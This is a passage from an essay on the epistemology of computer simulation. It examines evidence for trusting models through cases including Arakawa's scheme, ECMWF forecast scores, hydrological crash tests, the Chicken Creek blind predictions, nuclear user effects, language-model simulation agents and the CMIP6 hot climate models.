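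Akio Arakawa published a solution in 1966. When wind carries air around in a horizontal flow without friction, the average energy of motion and the average squared vorticity (vorticity is the local spin of the air) stay constant. Ordinary grid arithmetic doesn't reliably preserve either, but Arakawa found a way of combining values at neighbouring points that preserves both, apart from time-stepping errors. For the same energy, a wave half as long has four times as much squared vorticity, so energy can't pile up in short waves without raising the total squared vorticity, which Arakawa's arithmetic keeps constant.

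In *Computer simulation* (2007), Johannes Lenhard used this case to argue that a simulation's behaviour can shape the model directly rather than through theory. In his analysis, Arakawa assumed that the atmosphere conserves its kinetic energy, although friction turns some of it into heat. Lenhard held that the assumption was justified because the simulation now stayed stable and continued to resemble the atmosphere.

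Lenhard is probably right about why many modellers adopted the scheme, but he makes the assumption sound more false than it is. Arakawa's arithmetic applies only to the carrying of air by the wind, which does conserve energy. Modellers can add friction as a separate term, and it then removes energy as it should. A realist can therefore explain Arakawa's success too, because the scheme conserves energy as the real process does, and ordinary arithmetic doesn't. This doesn't make the whole simulation accurate, since a model can run stably for a century of simulated time and still have the wrong rainfall.

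### Carrying a technique to a new problem

Programmers have used artificial viscosity far beyond the problems for which Richtmyer designed it. *Numerical hydrodynamics in general relativity* explains that early simulations of matter under very strong gravity used a term modeled on his. LS-DYNA, a commercial program for simulating crashes and explosions, supplies both terms with default settings of 1.5 and 0.06, according to *Some Observations on Artificial Bulk Viscosity in LS-DYNA*. An engineer who keeps these defaults is doing what Winsberg describes, relying on a technique that has worked for other people.

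As with whole models, she can't tell from past successes alone whether her problem is similar enough to the earlier ones. The conservation argument is more informative because she can learn from it which conditions must hold. If the front is steady and the program conserves mass, momentum and energy, the argument also gives her a reason to expect the technique to work in an unfamiliar material.

Even a sound explanation may not cover everything a new user needs. Richtmyer's grid moved with the gas, so its cells crowded together where the gas was compressed. On grids fixed in space, artificial viscosity blurred the flow too much, and in the 1970s many programmers turned to other methods. Conservation can guarantee the jump on a fixed grid too, but the result may still be blurred. *A Posteriori Subcell Limiting of the Discontinuous Galerkin Finite Element Method* (2014) reports that artificial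 viscosity had become rare in one large family of shock programs and popular again in another. The grounds for trusting it seem to apply to particular combinations of technique and problem, much as adequacy does in Parker's account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking Hacking's term "self-vindicating" to mean that a technique justifies itself merely by being in use. If people checked simulations with artificial viscosity only against one another, nobody would notice the wall heating. The technique's track record is a reason to trust it because people compared the results with exact solutions and experiments.

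John Symons and Ramón Alvarado question whether trust in a method extends to the devices people build with it. We don't trust someone's arithmetic just because we trust the rules of arithmetic. A programmer may enter q in one equation and forget to enter it in the other, and artificial viscosity's long record of success would not reveal the mistake.

If nobody can explain why a technique works, people have to test it on the new kind of problem, as Landshoff did with his second term. Even with an explanation, they need to test whether the program carries out the technique correctly, and programmers now use Noh's problem for this. The LS-DYNA engineer can run it with her own grid and settings, compare the density near the wall with the exact answer, and find out how many cells to disregard in the results of her real simulation.

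## What a record of successful predictions shows about a new use

People often defend a simulation by pointing to successful past predictions. Those predictions may have come from the version they are about to use, from other programs that share its technique, or from earlier programs by the same group.

Suppose a group has forecast floods accurately for ten years and now rewrites its program. The new program has no forecasting record. The success of similar programs elsewhere is a reason to think that this kind of program can forecast floods, and the group's own success is a reason to think that its members usually catch their mistakes. The new program could still contain a coding mistake, so the group also has to test it, for instance on past floods that weren't used to tune it.

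### When a record transfers

Even if the program hasn't changed, its record may be weak evidence for a new use. Parker points out that, for the purpose at hand, a model's past successes "might not be especially relevant". They are good evidence only if five conditions hold:

- The new use involves the same variables. Accurate temperature forecasts are weak evidence about rainfall.
- The new circumstances lie within the range that the record covers. If a river model has only ever forecast wet years, it has no record for droughts.
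- The same processes control the outcome. A large river's height this evening depends mostly on water that is already upstream, while its height next spring depends on rain that hasn't fallen.
- The new use requires no more accuracy than the model has achieved.
- The record includes the failures.

Leaving out failures can make guesswork look like skill. Suppose 20 groups each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each group has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one will. If only that group publishes its results, readers see a perfect record.

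A simulation's record of successful predictions shows whether it has predicted the variables a new use needs, and how accurately. To judge whether the same processes control the new case, people also need to understand the system being simulated.

### Weather forecasts, scored every day

Physics-based weather forecasting probably has the best record of any large-scale use of simulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a program that estimates the current state of the atmosphere and uses physical laws to calculate the weather for the following days. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre collects 800 million observations a day, and this program uses 60 million of them. ECMWF also runs forecasting programs that learn from data, but their record is much shorter.

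*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program's average error in predicting a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead has fallen to slightly below 150 kilometres, the lowest so far. ECMWF also runs sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points and scores each set as a whole by how far it is from the observed temperature. The share of sets with an error score above 5°C has fallen from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent over 20 years.

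Daily scoring makes this record unusually informative. An evaluator who needs 59 successful trials can get them in two months. Neighbouring days aren't independent, since one storm can spoil several days' forecasts, but even counting only every fifth day, it would take less than ten months. Forecasters also learn of their errors within days and can look for the cause. ECMWF publishes largely the same scores each year, including unfavourable ones. It leads other centres in forecasting the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, but some have overtaken it for conditions near the ground, especially in the first few days of a forecast.

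A forecasting program's errors may fall only because the weather has become easier to predict. Haiden and colleagues therefore compare ECMWF's forecasts with two references, including a "persistence" forecast, which assumes that the weather will stay as it is. Errors in ECMWF's six-day forecasts recently reached their lowest level in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, the persistence forecast had also improved, so easier weather probably helped. It had become worse in the northern hemisphere, so the evidence that the program improved is stronger there.

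The other reference comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes with an older, fixed version of its program. When ECMWF's rainfall forecasts lost skill from 2022, the ERA5 forecasts did too, which suggests that the weather caused the drop. ECMWF's errors in cyclone position have stayed roughly constant relative to ERA5's in recent years, so their new low is partly due to a season in which cyclones were easier to predict.

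Most of ECMWF's forecasting record belongs to earlier versions of its system. It introduced a new version in November 2024 and planned another for May 2026. Each starts with almost no record of its own, so ECMWF compares it with its predecessor on the same weather. The 2024 version did better in 73 per cent of one large set of comparisons, though its results in the tropics were mixed. Forecasters noticed only after it was in service that some of its forecasts had become too extreme, and they expect to correct this in a later version. Decades of successful upgrades are a good reason to expect the next one to help, but it could still introduce a problem like this one.

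Even ECMWF's record of successful weather forecasts is only limited evidence that its model will work for a new use. In 2021 an upgrade made its errors in cloud cover larger but improved its forecasts of sunlight, because changes in how thick the clouds were made up for changes in how much sky they covered. The upgrade therefore gave solar power companies better forecasts but gave worse ones to astronomers who needed a clear sky.

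Different processes matter at different forecast ranges. Weather three days from now depends mostly on the present state of the atmosphere, while a forecast for a whole season relies more on slow influences such as the temperature of the tropical Pacific. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's seasonal forecasts showed only modest skill in 2025, when the Pacific exerted little influence, and that they missed the cold winter of 2024–25 in North America. Because the relevant processes differ, a good three-day record does not by itself support a climate projection for 2100.

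Different uses of the same forecast can also require different levels of accuracy. A storm surge affects about 160 kilometres of coast, so an official can use a three-day forecast with an error of 150 kilometres to put a region on alert, but not to decide which town to evacuate.

### Rivers in wet and dry years

Hydrologists have measured how much accuracy a model loses when they use it under new conditions. Their models estimate how much of the rain that falls on a catchment, the land that drains into a river, will reach the river. Hydrologists tune a few settings in these models to match past flows.

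In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed four tests, each checking whether a model still works away from the data used to tune it. Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009), in *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models*, describe them and report the scores of one model on 600 French catchments:

| Test | What the modellers do | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Tune on some years and test on other years in the same catchment | 0.80 |
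| Differential split-sample | Tune on wet years, for example, and test on dry ones | 0.79 |
| Proxy-basin | Tune on one catchment and test on another | 0.55 |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Change both the catchment and the climate | 0.54 |

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared errors to those from always predicting the river's average flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. A score of 0.80 means the model's squared errors are a fifth as large as those from using the average, and 0.55 means they are almost half as large. The modellers calculated these scores from the square roots of the flows so that floods would not dominate.

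Klemeš thought that passing all four tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. Andréassian and colleagues report that more than 20 years later, hydrologists routinely used only the first. They suggest that disappointing results put modellers off the harder tests. They recommend testing on hundreds of catchments and publishing the whole range of scores, since a modeller who tests on only a few can usually find one where the model works.

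In the French results, models lost almost no accuracy when moved to a different climate, but a lot when moved to a different catchment. However, in south-east Australia, Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) found that a model tuned to a river's wet years was not safe to use in its dry ones (*Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*). They chose the region because its climate varies much more than that of many other places. French wet and dry years may have been too alike to expose the problem.

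Coron and colleagues used 216 catchments and three models with between four and seven adjustable settings. For most catchments they had records from 1974 to 2006. They tuned each model on every available ten-year period, then tested it on every other ten-year period that didn't overlap with it, which gave up to 156 tests per catchment. For each test they calculated:

loss = (error with settings from the other period) / (error with the best settings for this period) − 1

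If the best settings give an error of 10 and the transferred ones give 12, the loss is 20 per cent. This separates the error added by transferring the settings from the error the model would have made even with the best ones.

Even when the two periods had similar rainfall, the median loss was 18 to 20 per cent. When the tuning period was 15 per cent wetter than the test period, the median loss rose to about 30 per cent for two of the models and 40 per cent for the third. Tuning on dry years and testing on wet ones caused less loss. Differences in temperature had no comparable effect.

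Models tuned on wet years also tended to predict too much water in dry years, and those tuned on dry years tended to predict too little in wet ones. When average rainfall differed from that of the tuning period by 10 to 20 per cent, the models typically misjudged the total volume of water by about 20 per cent. A reservoir manager who relied on a model tuned in a wet decade could therefore expect more water during a drought than would arrive.

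A small error in simulated evaporation can cause a large error in simulated river flow, because only about 15 per cent of the rain in these catchments reaches the river. Suppose 1,000 millimetres of rain falls in a year, 850 evaporates and 150 reaches the river. A model that understates evaporation by 3 per cent sends about 25 extra millimetres to the river, an error of 17 per cent in the flow. Coron and colleagues suspect that errors of this kind are a major cause of the losses in accuracy, because tuning can hide them in the original period.

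*Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought*, a later study of a longer dry spell, compares five models in 155 Australian catchments that went through 13 dry years. The models became worse on most measures and overestimated the flow. In many catchments in the region, the relationship between rainfall and river flow changed during the drought of about 1997 to 2009, and the change often lasted for years afterwards. The same rain then produced less river flow, so a record from before the drought was a poor guide even for years with familiar rainfall.

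Hydrologists disagree about how to prepare a model for a changing climate. Some tune it on a long record that includes many kinds of weather, and others tune it on the years most like the future they expect. The second approach ignores part of the record and requires hydrologists to know which similarities matter.

After testing a model on contrasting periods, hydrologists often tune it again on the whole record before using it, so the settings they use have not been tested. The earlier test result is evidence about the tuning method, and it applies to the new settings only if the method would have worked about as well with more data.

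### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

In 2020 researchers set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of groups in a common format. Because the groups submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, the researchers could score the failures along with the successes. They also compared each model with a simple baseline that assumed the number of deaths would stay near its most recent level.

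Forecasts of deaths became much less accurate as groups looked further ahead, and some models did worse than the baseline. Short forecasts were easier partly because of the lag between infection and death. Most people who will die next week are already infected, so a forecaster needs to know little about how the disease will spread. Deaths several months ahead depend on future infections, which in turn depend on new variants, vaccination and how people change their behaviour. A good one-week record therefore showed little about a group's ability to forecast those things.

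The baseline also shows that a good record proves little about how a model works. When deaths are changing slowly, repeating last week's number gives good predictions, even though that method represents nothing about the disease.

### Similarity as a reason to extend a model

Jacquart distinguishes three ways of extending a model: to a new purpose, to a new domain, or from a result in the model to a claim about the world. In her view, only similarity to the target justifies any of these extensions, even after repeated successes, since those may have been luck. She builds on Parker's analogy of a tool that has removed one nail from one wall. To tell whether it will remove another nail from another wall, we need to know more about the tool, the nails and the walls.

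The checklist of features that Jacquart recommends would supply this information. For example, someone can use an accurate scale model of the Moon to find the distance between two craters, but not to predict what a meteoroid would do to the surface, because the model contains no mechanism for forming craters. A checklist of the model's features would show this limitation in advance.

Her account fits the COVID-19 forecasts well. The baseline resembles an epidemic only in its latest number, so there is no reason to expect it to work once that number has changed a lot. In weather forecasting, the physical laws in the program are a reason to trust it in a storm unlike any in its record, though forecasters can also see from their daily scores when that trust is misplaced.

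The Australian rivers are a harder case. Coron and colleagues compare the Rose River with Pranjip Creek, two catchments that went through similar changes in climate. For the Rose River, the model whose results they show lost about the same accuracy whether or not rainfall had changed. For Pranjip Creek, its errors closely followed the change in rainfall. The model's features were the same in both cases. They tried to relate such differences to the characteristics of the catchments and their climates but could not, although the worst losses of accuracy tended to occur where little of the rain reached the river.

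Jacquart could reply that the model resembles one catchment more closely than the other. That is probably true, but hydrologists learned it from the tests. One of the three models includes a formula for water that moves underground between catchments, a process that Coron and colleagues suggest as a possible source of trouble. They call such formulas extremely simplified. A model can therefore include the right process from the checklist but represent it too crudely for a new climate, and modellers often need a test in contrasting conditions to find this out.

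### Nuclear weapons after the end of explosive tests

That kind of test is sometimes unavailable. The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. The weapons laboratories had long used simulations, adjusting some settings to match the results of explosions. They have since had to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. The plutonium in a weapon slowly decays, which damages the metal and leaves helium inside it, and other materials deteriorate too.

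Engineers still want to predict the same variable, the energy the weapon would release, and they may need the same accuracy. But parts of the weapons are now older than those in most of the explosive tests, so the record may not cover their condition. Engineers also can't assume that the settings they tuned to new weapons suit old ones.

Errors that cancelled in simulations of new weapons may also stop cancelling as the weapons age. For instance, a simulation might underestimate how much the plutonium compresses and overestimate the strength of the nuclear reactions, and ageing might change the first error but not the second.

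Laboratories can look for such errors without a nuclear explosion. They can measure how aged plutonium behaves under high pressure, or compress a substitute metal in the shape of a weapon and photograph it with X-rays. These experiments follow Jacquart's advice by checking whether the simulation represents the processes that ageing might change. If a simulation agrees with both the new measurements and the old explosions, an engineer has much better grounds for trusting it than if it agreed only with the old explosions.

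But the experiments test the parts separately, and the weapon depends on how those parts work together at temperatures and pressures that few experiments can reach. Engineers have to judge which changes could matter and how far the measurements apply. Unlike weather forecasters, who usually discover such mistakes within days, they may never find out if they are wrong.

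## The skill and judgment of the people who build and run simulations

An engineer who decides which signs of ageing matter in an old weapon relies on judgment gained by working with weapons and simulations, as well as on equations, proven techniques and past results. Winsberg counts this kind of skill among the reasons to believe a simulation that nobody can check against the world. How good a reason it is depends on what the skill consists of and how well skilled people do when tested.

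### What modellers have to decide

Modellers have to divide space and time into steps, and some of the rules for choosing them are simple. In many programs that compute each moment from the one before, the calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than one grid square in a single time step. A long wave in water of depth D travels at √(gD), which is about 31 metres a second where the sea is 100 metres deep. At that speed it crosses a square 1,600 metres wide in 51 seconds, so the time step has to be shorter than that. Where the sea is 1,000 metres deep, the wave crosses the same square in 16 seconds, so a modeller who extends the grid into deep water and keeps a 30-second step will get meaningless results.

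Some of the other choices can't be made by formula. Programs that simulate reactor accidents usually treat the plant as a network of one-dimensional pipes and volumes, and the user decides how to divide it up, a task called nodalization. If 30 kilograms of water a second flow down one side of the ring-shaped space around a reactor's core and 10 flow up the other, a user who represents the space as a single pipe gets only the net downward flow of 20, while one who represents it as two parallel pipes can reproduce both flows. Both users may have followed the manual, but only someone who knows reactors would expect the water to circulate like this in a particular accident.

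Modellers also judge which processes they can leave out, notice when a result can't be right, and know where a technique stops working. For example, an engineer who simulates a shock wave with artificial viscosity has to know that the cells next to a wall will be too hot.

### How much of the skill people could write down

People often call skill of this kind tacit, meaning that nobody has fully written it down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No team succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

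Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- **Relational:** People could write it down but haven't, because they take it for granted, keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it.
- **Somatic:** It depends on a person's body and brain. Physicists can describe how a cyclist balances, but nobody can learn to ride by reading the description.
- **Collective:** It belongs to a community and changes with it, like the sense of how close to stand to a stranger. People acquire it by living among others.

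Much of a modeller's skill seems to be relational, meaning it could be written down. For example, an experienced user could add a note to the manual explaining when to represent the ring-shaped space as two pipes. Recognising at a glance that a wobble in a graph comes from the grid is closer to somatic skill. A field's sense of how close a match needs to be is largely collective.

The distinction affects how far outsiders can check a modeller's work. Once someone writes down relational knowledge, any competent reader can examine it. Usually only another expert can check a trained eye or a shared sense of what is acceptable, and that expert may have learned from the same teachers.

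### The same program in different hands

Regulators rely on simulations of nuclear accidents, so nuclear engineers have studied how much the results depend on the user. Aksan and colleagues (1993) examined the problem in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines a user effect as any difference between calculations that use the same version of a program and the same specifications for a given plant or test facility.

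The evidence comes largely from international exercises in which several teams simulated the same experiment. With every program, results varied widely from user to user. An earlier review for the agency concluded that users had a dominant effect on the predictions. Engineers had expected a new generation of programs to reduce the problem drastically, but later exercises showed no such reduction.

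The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the differences between users' results to many small decisions and mistakes. Users divide the plant up differently, choose between alternative formulas and supply uncertain numbers, such as how much pressure the water loses at a bend. They can override the program's choice of time step, which in some programs changes the answer considerably. Some start the simulated accident before the simulated plant has settled into steady operation, and others make typing errors. The agency also warns against adjusting physical values to unrealistic levels to match an experiment, because the errors then offset each other.

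*Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes six users who simulated one cooling test with five different programs, so any differences could come from the people or the programs. Bormann, Madruga De Brito and colleagues (2018) avoided this ambiguity by giving 17 hydrologists the same model of a Greek catchment, with identical data and code, and asking them to tune it by hand. The results varied considerably, even among the experienced modellers. A good tuning strategy and enjoyment of the exercise seemed to matter about equally.

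### Ten predictions for Chicken Creek

Chicken Creek is a six-hectare slope in a mining area in north-east Germany. Engineers built it in 2005 by spreading two to three metres of sand over a layer of clay, so hydrologists knew unusually well what lay underground. *Comparative predictions of discharge from an artificial catchment* (Holländer, Blume and colleagues, 2009) reports how ten groups predicted how much water would flow out of the slope over three years. The organisers gave the groups weather records, the shape of the surface and of the clay, the soil texture, the starting groundwater levels and an aerial photograph, but withheld the measured flow.

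Hydrologists express the flow out of a catchment as a depth of water spread over its whole area. In the first year, 373 millimetres of rain fell and 113 flowed out, while predictions of the outflow ranged from 12 to 306. In the second year, the measured outflow was 105 millimetres and the predictions ranged from 19 to 346. Holländer and colleagues had hoped that the predictions would be similar for such a simple catchment. They concluded that the modellers' personal judgment was a major source of the differences. However, each group used its own model, so the study can't separate the effect of the modeller from the effect of the model.

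Most of the modellers saw that the soil was sandy and inferred that rain would sink in, but much of it ran over the surface. The aerial photograph showed gullies cut by running water, but only the user of a program called CoupModel acted on this evidence. Most groups also started with soil that was too wet. Several had first run their models repeatedly until the simulated soil moisture settled, which makes sense for a natural valley, but this catchment had just been built from fairly dry sand and had no groundwater yet.

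One group did notice an implausible result when its model sent 70 per cent of the rain into the outflow. The modellers knew that the share was below 30 per cent in that part of Germany. They expected more from ground with almost no plants, but thought 70 was too much. Even though the ground was nearly bare, they deepened the simulated root zone from 5 to 30 centimetres so that more water would evaporate. Their judgment improved the prediction to about 50 per cent, though the measured share was between 19 and 30 per cent.

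Experience didn't reliably produce better predictions either. In a follow-up, *Impact of modellers' decisions on hydrological a priori predictions*, Holländer, Bormann and colleagues (2014) scored each modeller's experience out of 15, based on factors such as years of work and the number of models used. The CoupModel user had the highest score, 12, and had taken surface runoff into account, but predicted only 12 millimetres for the first year. The closest prediction, 107 millimetres, came from a modeller with a score of 7, the lowest in that round. That modeller's model produced no surface runoff that year, and its predictions for the next two years were more than 50 per cent too high. Ten people are too few to show that experience doesn't help, but the case shows that a model can produce a good total through the wrong process, so one close prediction is weak evidence of skill.

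### Habit and custom

Modellers often choose a model for reasons other than how well it suits the problem. The Chicken Creek modellers most commonly chose one because it was available and they knew the code, or because they lacked the time and money to try another.

Melsen (2022), in *It Takes a Village to Run a Model*, interviewed 14 hydrological modellers at three institutes about why they made particular decisions, including their choice of spatial resolution, weather data and tuning period. She identified 83 motivations, and the most frequent was the experience of colleagues. Many others concerned time, resources and personal preference. Melsen concludes that a model's results depend on when and where people produce them.

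A survey of climate modelling groups that Frédéric Hourdin and colleagues published in 2017 found that almost all of them tuned their models by adjusting uncertain settings, usually to balance the energy that the simulated Earth absorbs against the energy it gives off. But they used different methods and tried to match different observations. Hourdin and colleagues thought modellers had told outsiders too little about tuning, and recommended documenting it.

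Following colleagues can be reasonable, because an institute's customs may preserve the lessons of many failed runs. A newcomer who copies them avoids mistakes that she wouldn't know how to look for. But a custom can mislead when the problem changes and nobody remembers the reason for it. The Chicken Creek modellers who let their soil moisture settle were following good practice, and they couldn't have learned from the practice itself that it didn't apply.

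### When judgment deserves trust

Alvarado (2020) argues in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* that scientists should trust a simulation only if its builders relied on strong theory and carefully chosen data, and if empirical evidence supports its results. Some philosophers think people can be entitled to believe something without evidence, as long as they have no reason for doubt. For example, a driver with a green light can assume that the cars on the other road will stop, without knowing anything about their drivers. Alvarado argues that this is not enough in science, so on his view a modeller's experience can't replace a test.

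Blind predictions, such as those for the artificial Chicken Creek catchment, test modellers' judgment because nobody can adjust a setting to match a flow they haven't seen. No model came close to the water balance measured there over the three years, but none of the participants had worked with an artificial catchment or in that climate. Weather forecasters have much more opportunity to correct their instincts because they learn within days whether they were right. Judgment therefore seems to deserve most weight when the person has received frequent, clear feedback on similar cases, and people who simulate things they can't check have often had the least feedback of this kind.

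The second round at Chicken Creek shows how hard it can be to tell whether modellers have learned something or are conforming to one another. The modellers met, compared their assumptions and visited the site, but received no new data. They saw the gullies and learned that a crust had formed on the sand, which makes water run off. Holländer and colleagues report that the average predicted outflow then fell by 60 millimetres a year, toward the measured value, and that the predictions varied much less.

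The modellers had good reasons to change their minds, so part of the improvement was probably learning. But they had also seen one another's answers. Imbert (2019), in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, lists bandwagon effects among the familiar ways communities go wrong, and argues that validating simulations has a social side. Most of the modellers also used findings from the joint paper on the first round, which gives the measured yearly outflow, and one used early information about the size of the outflow, so the second round may not have been fully blind. The modellers' predictions for changes in stored water differed more than in the first round, which suggests that they agreed more about the outflow than about what happened to the rest of the rain.

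Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately. Separate work also makes averaging more useful, because averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but not errors that people share. In the Greek study, the mean and median of the 17 hydrologists' simulations did better than the individual simulations. The ten first-round predictions for Chicken Creek, using the midpoint for the group that submitted several runs, average 147 millimetres for the first year. This was closer to the measured 113 than eight of the ten predictions. For the second year they average 199 millimetres, against a measured 105, and five of the ten predictions were closer. Many of the groups had made the same mistake about the initial wetness of the soil.

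### Making judgment visible

Nuclear engineers try to make expert judgment easier to criticise by writing it down before the calculation. They list the physical phenomena that could occur in a given plant during a given accident and rank them by their influence on the outcome. Evaluators use the ranking to decide which parts of the simulation program to examine most closely, since a poor formula is more likely to need correcting if it describes a highly ranked phenomenon. The ranking doesn't show that the program is adequate.

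If the Chicken Creek modellers had made such a list, many would probably have ranked surface runoff low, so the ranking alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake. But a reviewer with the aerial photograph could have asked them to explain the gullies. Without a list, the assumption that runoff matters little appears only as a process missing from the program, which is much harder to notice.

The Nuclear Energy Agency also recommends that modellers keep records detailed enough for a reader to trace where every number came from, and that an independent engineer check them. Some checks need so little judgment that a computer can do them. For example, rain that falls on a catchment must evaporate, flow out or stay there. In one group's results for the first year at Chicken Creek, 239 millimetres evaporated, 189 flowed out and 25 went into storage, a total of 453 millimetres, although only 373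 fell. The agency wants programs to report these totals routinely.

An auditor can examine the choices a modeller recorded, but can't easily examine alternatives the modeller never thought of. Reporting a range instead of a single prediction doesn't fully solve this, because someone must decide which uncertainties to include and how large they are. Kovtonyuk, in a doctoral thesis on nuclear safety, describes a user effect in the choice and use of these uncertainty methods as well. The agency accepts that nobody can eliminate the user effect, and says that detailed guidelines can't replace training and experience. D'Auria (2007), in *The 'Code-User Effect' and the International Training Program*, describes a training course for users of nuclear safety software, which ends with an examination. Passing is better evidence of skill than years of service because it shows that someone can solve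 the assigned problems, but the next reactor may pose a different problem.

### Language models that set up simulations

Engineers have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents based on language models, which learn mainly from text. Testing these agents is a new way to find out how much of the skill is tacit. If an agent can choose a suitable grid after learning only from manuals, papers and discussion forums, then those sources together contain enough to teach that choice, even if no single manual does.

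In 2025 Nayantara Mudur and colleagues published FEABench, a set of engineering problems that language models had to solve by operating COMSOL, a commercial simulation program. An agent built on a language model could read the program's responses and revise its work. The best method usually produced commands that COMSOL could execute. Writing such commands is part of the skill and takes human beginners a lot of time. But a simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong thing, as all ten of the first Chicken Creek predictions show.

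The FEABench problems also came with descriptions of the shapes, materials and physics involved, so someone had already decided what mattered. An agent that does well on them has shown that it can turn a description into a working simulation, but not that it would notice the gullies in a photograph and question its assumption about sandy soil. Later agents may do better at both, so the 2025 result is mainly useful for distinguishing the two abilities.

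Collins doubted that machines could acquire collective knowledge without taking part in a society. A language model is a hard case for his view, because it learns from an enormous amount of what people in a society have written to one another. But modellers publish many more successful simulations than abandoned ones, so an agent may learn a field's customs without learning why people adopted them. It could then let the soil moisture settle at Chicken Creek for the same reason the human modellers did.

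Blind prediction is a fair test for agents as well as people, but the organisers would need a new catchment because the measured flow at Chicken Creek was published in 2009 and an agent may have read it.

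## Climate models judged question by question

Climate modellers have been making blind predictions for more than 50 years. Their models work much like weather models, with grid boxes often about 100 kilometres wide at the surface and parameterisations for clouds. Chaos makes weather forecasts unreliable after a week or two because they have to get the order of events right. It need not make climate projections unreliable, because they only have to estimate how often each kind of weather will occur over several decades if emissions follow a stated path.

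People use the same few dozen climate models to predict how much the world will warm, whether a region will become drier, and whether winds and currents will change. The evidence is much stronger for some of these predictions than for others.

### How much the world will warm

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 or the year each projection ended. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 per cent uncertainty range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

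A projection can miss because the model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its makers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these errors using forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7. If ΔT is the warming and ΔF is the change in forcing caused by people, then:

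warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 2.0 W/m², and the world then warmed by 0.6°C from a forcing of 1.3 W/m². The projection was 50 per cent too high, but warming per doubling of CO2 was nearly the same in the model (1.67°C) and the world (1.71°C), so the error came from the assumed emissions.

Judged by how much they warmed for the forcing they received, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known example of this correction is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, but its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the average estimate of the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so by this rough calculation the model still warmed about a fifth too much for the forcing it received. The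 projection counts as consistent because the uncertainty in the observations is large enough to cover that difference.

Correcting for emissions also showed that one model had been right by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak. These errors partly cancelled. One of these models' projections, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, matched the observed temperatures but failed when Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with forcing.

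The 17 projections are not independent trials, since they all concern the same warming of one planet and three came from Hansen's 1988 model. The models are also obsolete, so their success is better evidence for the physics they share with today's models than for any model now in use. But nobody could have tuned them to temperatures that hadn't happened yet, and the projections of the early 1970s came when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. On a scale where a forecast of no change scores 0 and a perfect projection scores 1, the 17 projections averaged 0.69.

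### The models that ran too hot

Modelling groups around the world periodically run the same set of simulations and pool the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, relies heavily on these results. In the sixth round, CMIP6, many models simulated much more warming than expected.

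Parker's *Climate Science* (2024) describes a dilemma posed by the "hot" climate models. They performed well on the usual comparisons with past climate, and their developers considered them at least as good as earlier models. Yet many of them gave a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) well above 4.5°C. The likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C for decades, and a large 2020 review of evidence from physics, past climates and recent observations had just confirmed that values above 4.5°C were unlikely.

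In a more specific test, Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared simulated and observed warming from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases changed a lot and other influences changed little. A hypothetical example shows why the period matters. Over a century, greenhouse gases warm one model by 1.5°C, and particle pollution, which reflects sunlight, cools it by 0.5°C. Another model warms by 1.2°C and cools by 0.2°C. Both warm by 1.0°C overall, so the century's total warming can't distinguish them. If pollution then stays constant while greenhouse gases keep rising, the first model warms 25 per cent faster.

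Many of the hot models did badly on tests like this one. A model can score well on average over many variables and years and still perform poorly on the one response that matters for future warming.

The IPCC normally weights every model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". It fits a bell curve to the models' results and takes the range that covers the middle 90 per cent. Because the models have limitations, it claims only that the real change is "likely" to fall in that range, a probability of at least 66 per cent. Its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, treated global temperature differently. The IPCC averaged the ranges from three studies that had dropped some of the hot models or given them less weight, then averaged the result with the range from a much simpler model whose settings agreed with observations. It judged the real change "very likely" to fall in the final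 range, a probability of at least 90 per cent. In the highest-emissions scenario, that range was 2.4 to 4.8°C of warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100.

The IPCC also used other evidence to narrow its projections of ocean warming and sea level. For most other variables, including rainfall, it continued to weight all models equally because researchers had no comparably reliable way to weight some more than others.

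In the abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), Parker presents scientists' decision to exclude or down-weight hot models for some variables and not others as an example of judging models by their adequacy for a purpose. Scientists using a general ranking would have kept the hot models, since they looked at least as good as their predecessors. Scientists marked them down because of a test of their response to greenhouse gases, which largely controls future warming.

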